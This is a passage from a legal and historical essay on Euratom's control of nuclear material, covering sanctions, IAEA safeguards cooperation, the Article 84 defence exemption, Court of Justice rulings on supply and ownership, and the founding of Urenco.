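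The Commission has used administration once, after an accident in Germany. On 8 May 1990, workers at the Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) fabrication plant in Lingen left a pallet with three boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kg in all, outside near the empty containers and forgot it. Three days later another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed the containers were empty and relabelled them. The uranium went by ordinary lorry to Luxembourg airport, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to ANF's parent company in Richland, Washington. Staff there found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and ANF told the Commission the next day.

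In its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), the European Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert the material. ANF's annual stocktaking also agreed with its books to within about 0.1%. But the company had exported uranium without notice and failed to record the export, which the Commission considered too serious for a warning. The decision refers to a "significant quantity" of enriched uranium by weight, but the boxes contained only about 5 kg of uranium-235, roughly a fifteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for LEU.

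The administrators could give any instruction to ANF's managers and staff, but only on safeguards. Their term ran from 21 August to 21 December. ANF appealed in October, and an appeal normally suspends the sanction. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) required immediate enforcement, but it was issued on 7 December, two weeks before the sanction was due to end. By then ANF no longer objected to the administration continuing. In its final judgment in 1993, the Court rejected ANF's arguments that the export was a mistake, that the breach was already over and that the penalty was disproportionate. Södersten takes the case as evidence that the safeguards rules are "alive". It shows that the Commission can intervene in how a private company is run, but also that nobody noticed the uranium was missing until it had crossed an ocean and the recipient raised the alarm.

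The Commission has imposed sanctions in eight cases, seven of them warnings, by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's count. The latest, in 2006, concerned the British reprocessing site at Sellafield. EUobserver's *Brussels warns UK over Sellafield nuclear material* reported that the site's accounting standards did not meet Euratom's rules. Four of the eight cases were in Britain and one was in France. Both countries were exempt from compulsory IAEA safeguards as nuclear-weapon states, so Euratom was inspecting civil material there that the global system did not fully cover.

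The small number of sanctions could mean that operators behave well or that the Commission prefers to settle matters quietly. The Commission has never withdrawn material from an operator. Taking a power station's fuel could cut off electricity to people who had done nothing wrong, so the threat of withdrawal is hard to reconcile with the Community's duty to keep its members supplied.

### Sharing the work with the IAEA

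When the NPT came into force, Euratom had been inspecting its members for more than a decade, and they wanted to keep that system. Södersten explains that some governments did not want IAEA inspectors, particularly Soviet ones, in their plants and preferred Euratom inspectors, who could be their own nationals. The obvious objection to relying on Euratom alone was that its members would in effect have been inspecting themselves.

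The solution was a 1973 agreement between Euratom, its non-nuclear-weapon members and the IAEA, which took effect in 1977. Operators report to the Commission, which passes the accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors from the two bodies work together under a protocol meant to avoid unnecessary duplication. The IAEA can still act separately, and it has carried out some unannounced inspections without telling the Commission beforehand. Since 2004, an additional protocol has also given it wider access. In January 2010 the two bodies agreed to introduce "integrated safeguards" in all the non-weapon members with significant nuclear activities. These generally mean fewer routine inspections of declared material in return for more visits at short notice.

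Euratom's rules apply from the ore onwards, while IAEA safeguards under the NPT begin at a later stage of processing. Euratom can also give orders to companies and punish them, which the IAEA cannot do. The IAEA, however, looks for undeclared activities and can report a state to the UN Security Council. In France, Euratom covers all civil material, while the IAEA inspects only certain civil installations.

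### A consignment from mine to reactor

To see how the system works, suppose a German power company needs 20 tonnes of uranium fuel enriched to 4.05%, roughly a year's supply for a large reactor. With tails of 0.20%, it has to buy about 151 tonnes of natural uranium. The purchase is hypothetical, since Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but the rules are current. The uranium comes from Canada. Canada and Kazakhstan were the EU's two top suppliers in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. A Canadian plant converts the uranium and a German plant enriches it.

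| Stage | Owner | Who may use it | Who must sign | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium oxide from a Canadian mine | The mining company, then the power company | The owner | Seller, power company and Supply Agency | Not Euratom; the IAEA starts after further processing |
| Conversion to uranium hexafluoride in Canada | The power company | The power company | Power company and converter; the Agency acknowledges | The IAEA |
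| Natural uranium hexafluoride at the German enrichment plant | The power company | The power company | Power company and enricher; the Agency acknowledges | Euratom and the IAEA |
| Enriched uranium | Euratom | The power company | Nobody signs a transfer of title | Euratom and the IAEA |
| Fuel assemblies | Euratom | The power company | Power company and fabricator; the Agency acknowledges | Euratom and the IAEA |
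| Plutonium and enriched uranium in spent fuel | Euratom | The power company | The Agency authorises storage | Euratom and the IAEA |

When the Agency signs the original purchase contract, it can influence where a company's uranium comes from without owning any of it. In November 1993 the German company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems submitted a contract to buy natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. On 29 December it formally accused the Agency of failing to act. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) records that the Agency signed on 6 January 1994, on condition that none of the uranium came from the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics.

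In the imaginary purchase, the power company still owns the uranium when it reaches the enrichment plant. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes how suppliers deliver natural uranium to its plants as uranium hexafluoride. Enrichment produces about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium and 131 tonnes of tails. Euratom now owns the enriched uranium, while national law and the enrichment contract determine who owns the tails. The power company can still use the fuel and still bears any fall in its value, so its practical position has hardly changed.

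If the same plant had enriched uranium for a Japanese company and sent it back to Japan, Euratom would have inspected the material but would never have owned it. If the German company had used an enrichment plant outside the EU, Euratom's ownership would have begun when the enriched uranium was imported.

Euratom has a co-operation agreement with Canada, and operators have to record any safeguards obligations it attaches to the Canadian uranium, even after enrichment. If a plant mixes this uranium with other uranium, the same proportion of the product carries those obligations.

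Plutonium becomes Community property as it forms in the reactor, without any transaction. The power company keeps the spent fuel and has to account for it. If it wanted to send the plutonium or the remaining enriched uranium abroad for another company to keep, it would have to go back to the Supply Agency, and the Commission would have to authorise the export.

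## The exemption for weapons material in France and Britain

Euratom has never owned the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in French or British weapons, and its inspectors have no right to count them. However, Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, writes that early in the negotiations the treaty was going to ban members from all military nuclear work. The main reason was fear of a German bomb. European treaties rested on equal rights, so France could bind West Germany only by accepting the same ban.

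### The French refusal

West Germany had already promised in October 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not cover weapons made in another country. *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999) reports that Adenauer also qualified the promise by invoking the legal rule that an undertaking may lapse if circumstances change, and that the treaty behind it was valid only until 1998.

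France had not promised to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1952 its parliament approved a plan to produce more than 50 kg of plutonium a year in reactors whose fuel could be removed after a short time, which yields plutonium suited to weapons. That same year, the six governments signed a treaty to create a common European army. The treaty would have limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year. Soutou estimates that a bomb required five to ten kilograms, so a country that kept to the limit would have needed at least ten years to produce enough for one. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, and Soutou considers the plutonium limit one of the essential reasons, though the least known. Parliament would probably have rejected the Euratom Treaty too if it had contained a similar limit.

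Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in early 1956, at first said he would prefer France to give up military nuclear research. Some of his ministers and the Gaullists disagreed, and by July he was assuring the National Assembly that Euratom would not hinder the development of a French bomb. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the early talks, proposed a moratorium under which France would not make or test a bomb before January 1961 but could continue to develop one. According to Deschamps's *Euratom and France's military plans*, the French interpreted even this moratorium very restrictively.

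The German government already objected that Euratom would bind it more tightly than France. It also feared that France would use military secrecy to escape the inspections and data exchanges that bound its partners, while those partners indirectly helped French weapons research. The fear was reasonable. Deschamps reports that most French politicians and the managers of the French atomic energy commission hoped the Six would pay for part of the civil programme, which would free French money for the military one.

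The Suez crisis strengthened the French position. After that humiliation, French leaders wanted nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and on 5 December 1956 a secret decree set up a committee for military uses inside the atomic energy commission, according to CVCE. Adenauer gave way in January 1957 because he was determined to get the Common Market, and accepted that Euratom would not supervise fissile material in installations that served a member's national defence.

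### What Article 84 exempts

The exemption is in the third paragraph of Article 84 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. It covers "materials intended to meet defence requirements" only while they are being "specially" processed for that purpose or, after processing, while they are in a military establishment "in accordance with an operational plan".

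Read literally, the exemption is quite narrow. Plutonium in a power reactor or its spent fuel stays under safeguards even if the government intends to use it in warheads. Safeguards stop when special processing starts, for instance when a plant begins to turn the plutonium into metal parts for a warhead. If the finished parts went to a civilian warehouse instead of a military one, safeguards would apply again. The paragraph does not settle whether reprocessing can itself count as special processing. This gap matters because reprocessing is the step that first makes the plutonium usable in a weapon.

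The exemption is otherwise broad. A state may take any amount of material without the Commission's consent. The exemption also names no country, so any member state could use it unless another commitment prevented it from doing so.

Euratom owns only material under its safeguards, so its ownership of the ten kilograms of plutonium ends when special processing for weapons begins. The government does not have to buy the plutonium from Euratom or ask permission to use it. Common ownership therefore gives Euratom no veto over the plutonium's use in weapons, which was the use that worried people most.

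Euratom's inspectors also do not have to check that material is in peaceful use. Mallard (2010), in *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. American inspectors at the time applied a "control of finality", verifying that the end use was not military, while Euratom's applied a "control of conformity", verifying that the real use matched the declared one. If a plant declared a military use, Euratom's inspectors could only confirm, up to a point, that the declaration was true.

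Mallard also argues that American senators may not have realised what they were giving up when they approved co-operation with Euratom in 1958. He thinks uranium that the United States sold to Germany for peaceful purposes could have gone on to France, and plutonium from it could have ended up in French warheads. This claim seems too strong, since Article 77 also requires the Commission to enforce any conditions that Euratom has accepted from a foreign supplier. The risk was greatest for material that came without such conditions, including the uranium that France mined itself.

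### Military material in France and Britain

France first tested an atomic bomb on 13 February 1960, according to CVCE, eleven months before Spaak's moratorium would have ended. The plutonium for the French arsenal came from both military and civil reactors. *Countries*, a survey by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that France made about 7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in all. Three reactors at Marcoule in southern France were built for the purpose, and two others there, which mainly made tritium for weapons, added 700 to 800 kg. France also made weapons plutonium in its gas-cooled power reactors. Phénix, an experimental fast reactor that started up in 1973, contributed about 340 kg, or more than 40 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

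Civil and military work overlapped, and the inspectors had little control over the boundary between them. According to Soutou, France was supposed to tell Brussels only the quantities it set aside for military use, and apparently did not do even that. If he is right, Euratom could count the material that remained on the civil side but had no official figure for what had left it. Fouquet (2019), in *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View*, adds that inspectors who found material in military use had no power to stop that use.

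Britain had kept out of the negotiations in 1955, partly because its civil and military programmes depended on each other. When it joined the Community in 1973, it had been a nuclear power for two decades, and Article 84 exempted its weapons material, as it did France's. Euratom inspected British civil plants but not the weapons factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield, and it did not own the plutonium at those factories.

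Both countries later let the IAEA inspect part of their civil nuclear industry. Britain made an agreement with the IAEA and Euratom in 1976 that covered its non-military installations. France concluded a similar agreement by 1980, but Fouquet notes that it applied only to the materials France chose to offer. France had refused to sign the NPT in 1968, though it said it would respect the treaty's spirit, and it joined only in 1992.

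### The Jason reactor case

Article 84 deals only with safeguards, and for decades it was unclear whether the rest of the treaty applied to military activities. The British government thought it did not. The Commission rejected this view in September 2001, but the government repeated it to Parliament that December, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. By then, an English court had dismissed a challenge, based partly on Euratom rules, to permits for disposing of radioactive waste from the weapons factories, according to Estates Gazette.

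The question reached the Court of Justice in a case about Jason, a 10-kilowatt reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London. The Ministry of Defence used it from 1962 to 1996 for training and research in support of nuclear submarines. When Britain dismantled the reactor, the Commission asked for data on how it would dispose of the waste. It made the request under Article 37, which lets the Commission check whether a disposal plan could lead to contamination in another member state. Britain refused to provide the data, and the Commission sued.

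The Commission argued that protecting people from radiation was an indivisible aim, and that waste from a military reactor was as dangerous as waste from a civil one. It did not claim any right to inspect weapons. Britain, supported by France, replied that the whole treaty was about civil uses. Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, whose job was to advise the judges, mostly agreed with the Commission. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he thought governments had to hand over data on such waste unless doing so would harm essential national security interests, and that this exception did not cover a training reactor in Greenwich.

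The judges usually follow such advice, but here they did not. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (Case C-61/03), decided on 12 April 2005, the Court held that the treaty is "not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes". According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the Court gave two reasons. First, the treaty's preamble refers to peace and the peaceful development of atomic energy. Second, the treaty that set up the Common Market, signed by the same six states on the same day, contains special exceptions for national defence, while the Euratom Treaty has none. The Court concluded that Euratom's founders had not needed such exceptions because military activities were outside the treaty altogether.

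The obvious objection to the second reason is that the third paragraph of Article 84 looks very much like an exception for national defence. If the treaty never applied to military activities, it is hard to see why the negotiators wrote a detailed rule on when safeguards stop. The Court's conclusion still fits the history better than its reasoning does. France had insisted throughout that Euratom must not restrict its weapons programme, and would hardly have accepted Commission oversight of military sites through the chapter on health.

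The judgment also made the exemption look wider. Article 84 exempts material at particular stages of processing and in particular places, but the Court based the exemption on the purpose of the activity. A government could now argue that plutonium is outside the treaty as soon as it assigns it to weapons, before any special processing has begun. The judges did not have to decide this because the case was about waste. In December 2005, Geelhoed advised the Court to dismiss another Commission action, which concerned emergency information for people in Gibraltar about a British nuclear submarine (Times Higher Education, 2005).

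### Present stocks and the new French warheads

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives estimates for the start of 2025. France had about 6 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them, and 99.5 tonnes that it declared as civilian. Euratom safeguards covered 99.25 tonnes of the civilian plutonium. Britain, which has left Euratom, had 3.2 tonnes of military plutonium and 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium.

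Unlike its separated plutonium, most of France's highly enriched uranium (HEU) is military. IPFM estimates the military stock at 25 tonnes, give or take 6, compared with 3.8 tonnes of unirradiated civilian material. Euratom therefore safeguards about 94% of France's separated plutonium by weight, but only about 13% of its unirradiated HEU.

France stopped large-scale production of military plutonium in 1992 and of HEU in 1996, but it can still build more weapons with material it already has. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in the number of French warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). He also said France would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, as the Washington Examiner's *Macron goes nuclear with increases to French warhead arsenal* (2026) reported. According to IPFM, France has said it will use material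 recovered from warheads it retired in the 1990s.

A lack of plutonium is unlikely to constrain France. It had previously declared fewer than 300 warheads, and at the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg per warhead, 6 tonnes would be enough for about 1,500. France therefore does not need to take plutonium from civil stocks, and under Article 84 it does not have to consult Euratom about using its military stocks.

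Macron will also allow French aircraft with nuclear weapons to deploy temporarily to allied countries, according to Newsday (2026). Deployment to another Euratom member would probably not bring the warheads under Euratom safeguards, because Article 84 refers to "a military establishment" without specifying whose.

### Whether the exemption defeated the purpose

The exemption for members that make nuclear weapons is hard to defend if Euratom's purpose was to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Fouquet argues that the exemption weakened Euratom from the start and divided France from its partners. Mallard, drawing on archives that opened in the 1990s, concludes that Euratom's drafters wanted the United States to help a united Europe acquire nuclear weapons.

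Soutou's best evidence is a secret agreement on military co-operation that the French and German defence ministers made in early 1957, during the Euratom talks. Italy joined that November. The three countries planned to build an enrichment plant together, and he thinks Germany and Italy would clearly have had some access to the resulting weapons, either under joint control or by delivery in a crisis. Charles de Gaulle ended the project soon after he returned to power in June 1958.

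This shows that senior ministers did not regard Euratom as a barrier to nuclear weapons, even for Germany. It is weaker evidence of the treaty's purpose, because the three governments ran their project outside Euratom and kept it secret. The earlier plan to ban all military work is also hard to reconcile with a treaty designed from the beginning to produce bombs. A simpler explanation is that France wanted to be free to pursue military work and Germany eventually stopped resisting.

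On the more favourable view, the exemption was a concession needed to control all other material. Euratom did help keep West Germany a state without nuclear weapons, but Skogmar overstates its role in concluding that this was its main long-run effect. Article 84 would have exempted a German weapons programme on the same terms as a French one. De Gaulle's decision and the NPT, which West Germany signed in November 1969, did more to rule out a German programme. Euratom's inspectors, however, had been in German plants for a decade by then. Germany could not have used material from those plants for weapons without either deceiving the inspectors or declaring it, which would have caused a political crisis.

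The favourable view is also more realistic about the alternatives. The French parliament had already rejected one treaty that restricted France's plutonium, and there is little reason to think it would have accepted another. Without the exemption there would probably have been no Euratom, and France would have built its bomb anyway, with less outside inspection of its civil plutonium. That civil stock now weighs about sixteen times as much as the military stock.

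## 1958 to 2006: The supply monopoly in practice and in court

When the Supply Agency began work on 1 June 1960, uranium was already plentiful. The negotiators of the Euratom Treaty had expected a shortage and given the Agency strong powers to deal with one. The Agency used these powers lightly, even though the Court of Justice confirmed in 1971 that they were still in force.

### What the Agency did during the glut

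Buyers of nuclear material had little need of rationing. Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission, writes in *Permanence of Powers* (1973) that far more material became available, and nuclear power grew much more slowly, than the treaty's drafters had anticipated. The United States had also begun to allow exports of enriched uranium for civil use, and it signed a co-operation agreement with Euratom on 8 November 1958.

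The Agency therefore adopted a simplified procedure for natural uranium in its rules of 5 May 1960, before it had opened. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) describes how it worked. A company chose its own supplier, negotiated a contract within the Agency's general conditions, and sent it to the Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the rules treated it as having concluded the contract, without having to negotiate or sign it.

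The Commission argued that this preserved the Agency's monopoly, because an unsubmitted contract was void. The French government replied that the Agency had never used its power to reject a contract. It also cited a note of November 1960 in which the Agency acknowledged that the rules were mainly a way to avoid balancing supply and demand in certain market conditions. The procedure was a sensible response to a glut, but it meant that the treaty's system for sharing out supplies would be untested if a shortage came.

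The Agency was more active with enriched uranium, which came almost entirely from the United States. It negotiated each purchase together with the buyer and the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Americans wanted to know who would use the material and for what, so the Agency never combined several companies' orders into one contract. According to the French government, the Agency also let companies sign contracts for 20 to 25 years, which quickly used up the total the United States had promised Euratom. The Commission answered that demand had never exceeded the agreed maximum.

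France also had a commercial grievance. It had decided to build its own enrichment plant to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly, and it wanted its partners to pay a normal price for secure European supplies, but they preferred cheap imports. In 1959 the Commission turned down a French offer of enriched uranium because of its price. The French government thought the Agency should at least have favoured Community producers when prices were equal. France had called the Agency's monopoly non-negotiable in 1956, but by the mid-1960s that monopoly was doing little for French industry.

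### The review of 1964 and the French contracts

The drafters knew they were guessing about the market, so Article 76 provided for a review. The Council could amend the supply chapter at any time by a unanimous vote. After the treaty's first seven years, which ended on 31 December 1964, the Council could also confirm the chapter as it stood. If it did not, new provisions "shall be adopted".

The Commission sent the Council amendments on 28 November 1964. France warned at the same meeting that the legal position would become completely uncertain in January unless the Council confirmed the existing chapter before then. The Council discussed the amendments in early 1965 but neither confirmed the chapter nor replaced it.

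France then acted as if the chapter had lapsed. Roemer (1971), who advised the Court in the later case, recounts in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* that in November 1965 the government told French companies that the supply rules no longer applied. It stopped sending the Commission annual reports on uranium prospecting and stopped proposing members for the Agency's consultative committee.

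The French atomic energy commission (CEA) then bought and sold material without telling the Agency. It imported 3,555 kg of uranium enriched to 1.15% from a centre at Kahl in Germany, some plutonium from Canada and 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's national electricity company. It also supplied about 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4.7% to the Italian nuclear research committee. The Italian plutonium alone was more than 14 times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

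Inspection reports revealed these deals in 1968, after the trade had taken place. Nobody accused France of diverting the material, and its legal position was no secret, so the episode was a failure of supply control rather than of safeguards. It still matters because it showed that weapon-usable plutonium could change hands between two members without the Agency's knowledge.

### Commission v France (1971)

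The Commission wrote to the CEA in April 1969 and took France to court in March 1971. Roemer noted that this was the first dispute between a Community institution and a member state over Euratom law.

France had a serious textual argument. If the chapter stayed in force whether or not the Council confirmed it, the drafters would have had no reason to mention confirmation. The different language versions did not settle the matter. Brush reports Roemer's view that the German and Dutch texts clearly kept the chapter in force, while the French and Italian ones were less clear.

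In its best reply, the Commission pointed out that the Council could confirm the chapter by a simple majority but needed unanimity to adopt new rules. The lower threshold makes sense if confirmation only kept existing rules in force, since it would be odd for a simple majority to revive a whole chapter that had already lapsed.

The Court ruled on 14 December 1971 that the chapter remained in force. "It cannot be presumed that provisions of the Treaty have lapsed," the judges wrote. The member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred powers to it, and those powers could return to the states only under an express provision of the treaty. Article 76 was meant to let the Council adapt the supply system, and an interpretation that abolished the system would defeat that purpose. Until the Council decided, the chapter would continue temporarily. This also answered the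 French point about confirmation, because a decision to confirm the chapter would still have an effect, which was to make it permanent.

France had also argued that the Agency's role was a formality. The judges accepted that the Agency's work had not produced a market price for enriched uranium and plutonium, because there was practically only one supplier. But they found that the Agency's part in the agreement with the United States had guaranteed equal access to users in different member states. In any case, a change in the market did not make the rules optional. France also could not use the legal uncertainty as an excuse, since it could have sued the Council for failing to act.

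The Court sided with France only on the missing annual reports. It dismissed that complaint because the CEA's published reports contained much of the same information and the Commission had never asked for more.

Brush notes that after 1965 France continued to buy American enriched uranium under contracts that the Supply Agency also signed. The Court did not mention this. The French government was apparently willing to accept the Agency's authority when it needed American fuel. Brush also thinks that a ruling for France would have been intolerable in practice, because the Agency was a party to many long-term contracts and none of them provided for its disappearance.

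The judgment preserved the Agency's powers but did not require anyone to use them. In 2018 the supply chapter was still in force on the "temporary" basis of 1971. *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional* (Handrlica, 2018) reports that every attempt to amend the chapter since the 1960s had failed, and that the Commission has never applied it to member states in the way the treaty foresaw. The 2002 European Parliament study observes that governments appear to use only parts of the treaty, and only when it suits them. The Agency did sometimes insist on conditions, as with the Russian uranium in the contract at issue in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* (1997).

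### Ruling 1/78 on protection against theft

The case against France was about supply, and the Court did not rely on the Community's ownership of fissile material. Ownership became important in a 1978 case. The IAEA was preparing a convention that would oblige states to guard civil nuclear material, plants and shipments against theft and sabotage. The draft allowed only states to join, and Belgium asked the Court whether Euratom's members could join without Euratom.

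In *Ruling 1/78*, issued on 14 November 1978, the European Court of Justice held that member states could not make commitments on guarding nuclear material without the Community. Part of its reasoning concerned the treaty's chapters on supply and safeguards. The Community could not run a supply policy properly if its members made such commitments on their own. Some participants in the case thought that safeguards covered only what lawful holders did with their material, not theft. The Court accepted that theft had not been a prominent worry in 1957, but it held that safeguards were meant to cover any diversion of material that threatened security.

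The Commission and the Council had hardly mentioned ownership in their earlier exchanges about the convention, but the Court found it directly relevant. Under the treaty, many holders had the right to use fissile material for economic purposes, but a single public body owned it and kept the ultimate right to dispose of it. When a new danger called for action in the general interest, the owner was the natural body to respond. In the Court's view, the treaty gave the Community ownership partly to avoid gaps in the law when something unforeseen happened.

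The judges declined to say exactly where the owner's powers stopped and the holders' rights began. They also described ownership as the legal basis of the supply and safeguards systems, which is hard to accept because both systems also cover natural uranium, which Euratom does not own. Their argument about unforeseen dangers is more convincing because it gives ownership a purpose that the detailed rules on supply and inspection cannot fully serve.

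The ruling left some powers with the member states. National property law governed most nuclear plants, and governments remained responsible for prosecuting and extraditing thieves. Euratom and its members would therefore have to join the convention together.

This affected the negotiations in Vienna. The Council gave the Commission detailed instructions on 18 September 1979, and the Commission proposed a clause that would let Euratom join alongside its members. Participants at an informal meeting that month could not agree on the terms. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection* (1979) reports that governments accepted a compromise in October after "extensive bargaining". The compromise opened the convention to international organisations made up of sovereign states, provided the organisations had the necessary powers. The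 negotiators also had to rewrite the dispute procedure, because the International Court of Justice cannot hear cases to which Euratom is a party.

Representatives of 58 states and one organisation, Euratom, took part in the talks. The Community therefore had its own negotiator alongside those of its member states. This arrangement lasted, and in 2007 the European Commission adopted a decision on joining an amended version of the convention (*Commission Decision of 19 December 2007*, 2007).

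### The British reaction

British politicians noticed the weight the Court had given to ownership. On 11 December 1978 the Labour MP David Stoddart asked what the government would change in the ownership, sale and movement of fissile material in Britain, and in the defence of its nuclear sites. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that the government was studying the whole ruling carefully and that its "wider ramifications may well not become clear for some time" (Hansard, 1978). He promised to keep MPs informed because accountability to Parliament on nuclear matters was "a vital national interest".

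The same day, a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the ruling did not affect Britain's obligations under the NPT, according to Hansard. In January 1979 Benn gave a narrower account of the ruling, advising that the Community would have to be associated with its members in accepting the convention, though its exact role was still undecided (Hansard, 1979). Britain kept a clear responsibility to protect the material on its territory, and nobody had suggested changing the safeguards regulation.

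That July the new Conservative energy secretary, David Howell, answered another parliamentary question from Stoddart by saying that the issues were complex and the government was still considering them. The concern was understandable, because a country with nuclear weapons had just learned that another body held the ultimate right to dispose of its civil plutonium. But the ruling had little bearing on British defence, since the draft convention, like the treaty, excluded military material.

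### The Brazilian uranium cases (2006)

Nearly thirty years later, a bankruptcy led a private company to rely on Community ownership. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), which supplied fuel to Brazil's power stations, had bought enrichment from Urenco in the 1980s and stored the enriched uranium in Germany. According to Nuclear Engineering International, INB decided in 1993 to make money from part of this stock through Nuexco Exchange, a Swiss dealer. Under an arrangement resembling a loan, a buyer would take the uranium, pay INB for its use and later return the same amount of similar material.

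Nuexco's American sister company went bankrupt in 1995, and proceedings against the Swiss company followed a little over a year later. INB wanted its uranium back, but the Swiss bank UBS claimed it as security under an earlier deal with Nuexco, and a Texan power company that had dealt with the American firm claimed to own it. A German court ruled against INB, which argued on appeal that the uranium had never legally changed hands. Urenco had enriched it inside the Community, and INB said nobody had obtained the Commission's permission for the transfer.

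The appeal court in Oldenburg sent the Court of Justice eleven questions, which appear in Poiares Maduro's opinion in *Case C-123/04* (2006). Several directly concerned Community ownership. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* covers material that someone has "produced or imported", and the German judges asked whether enriching uranium counts as producing it. They also asked whether anyone could hold ordinary German title to material that belonged to the Community, and whether a holder's unlimited right of use was itself a kind of property.

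The Court answered on 12 September 2006 without interpreting Article 86. The ruling, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), dealt with the supply rules:

- Enrichment is a form of processing, so the Article 75 exemption from the supply rules can apply to it.
- The uranium that a customer gets back does not have to be the same uranium, as long as its quality and quantity match.
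- A foreign company does not become subject to the treaty's rules for Community companies just by buying enrichment in the Community, or by storing or trading enriched uranium there.
- Foreign companies do not need the Commission's consent under Article 73 for deals among themselves over enriched uranium stored in the Community.

Nuclear Engineering International thought the ruling would probably defeat INB's claim. The ruling was also a setback for the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered* (2006), the Commission wanted all enrichment contracts to go through the Supply Agency, whereas the Court required companies only to notify the Agency. Foreign owners could therefore trade enriched uranium in a German store without the Commission's approval. The Court did not decide whether Article 86 could ever make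 such a sale void.

### Whether Community ownership is a legal fiction

Mildenstein, the Commission lawyer, calls the Community's ownership nominal. It could even be called a legal fiction, and the French contracts of the 1960s support that description. The 116 kg of plutonium that the CEA bought from Italy already belonged to the Community under Article 86, yet neither the seller nor the buyer consulted the Supply Agency. The Commission then won its case by relying on the treaty's supply chapter. The Brazilian dispute was directly about who owned some enriched uranium, but the Court dealt with it without explaining what Community ownership meant.

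Even Ruling 1/78 supports ownership less than it first appears to, because the Court had already found that members would interfere with the Community's supply powers if they joined the convention alone. It would probably have reached the same result if the Community had owned no fissile material.

Still, ownership has had effects, mostly outside the plants. It met the American condition of 1956, and the 1958 agreement gave companies in every member state access to American enriched uranium through Euratom. The supply chapter let the Agency manage those deliveries, but Washington probably would not have offered the same terms without common ownership. In 1978 ownership also gave the Court a reason to include the Community in talks on a danger that the treaty did not mention.

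Euratom's ownership also makes it harder for a government to claim exclusive control of the civil plutonium on its territory. A government cannot make itself the owner by passing a national law, and France did not try to. Even when France refused to deal with the Supply Agency, it claimed only that the supply chapter had lapsed, and argued that the safeguards chapter could operate without it. This protection does not cover defence material, which is exempt.

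## 1970 onwards: Jointly owned enrichment plants

When the six founders of Euratom argued about who should own enriched uranium, they expected to buy most of it from the United States. By 1970 centrifuges offered western Europe its own supply, and governments had to decide who would own the plants. A plant in every country would have given each country the means to make weapons material, while the American planners of 1946 had wanted an international authority to own all enrichment plants. Two European consortia took a middle course, with several countries sharing one enrichment business. Urenco, founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, gave its partners both enriched uranium and centrifuge technology, whereas the French-led Eurodif gave its investors only enriched uranium.

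### How three governments control Urenco

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force. Each had been developing centrifuges, and they agreed to combine their research and sell enrichment only through joint companies. The *Treaty of Almelo* (UK government text, 1971) gives each country the right to an equal stake and bars all three from running rival commercial centrifuge businesses.

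A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the companies and can give them binding orders. It takes all its decisions unanimously, so each government has a veto over exports of equipment and material, transfers of information to other countries, licences to use the technology abroad and the location of major plants.

The partners also promised that nothing from their collaboration would help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The promise expressly covers the partners themselves, so it applies to West Germany and the Netherlands. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons in any of the three countries, including Britain.

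The treaty left German and Dutch obligations to Euratom unchanged. Euratom's ownership rules therefore apply to the enriched uranium at Urenco's German and Dutch plants, while the three governments control the centrifuges. Their control starts earlier than Euratom's ownership, because Britain and the Netherlands must agree before Urenco builds a major plant in Germany.

The treaty's supply commitment is also firmer than Euratom's. Urenco must do its best to meet orders from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. If it cannot raise enough money, the customer's government can pay the difference, and Urenco must then deliver. The obligation covers only enrichment, so the customer still has to obtain the uranium.

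The main weakness of the design is that all three countries know how to build the machines. Since July 1981 any of them has been able to leave on a year's notice. The rules on secrecy and peaceful use would stay in force until the partners agreed on replacements, but a departing country would keep its knowledge.

### How A. Q. Khan copied the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory and subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that within a week Khan was visiting the Almelo enrichment plant, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year he spent 16 unsupervised days translating the designs of two advanced German centrifuges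 into Dutch.

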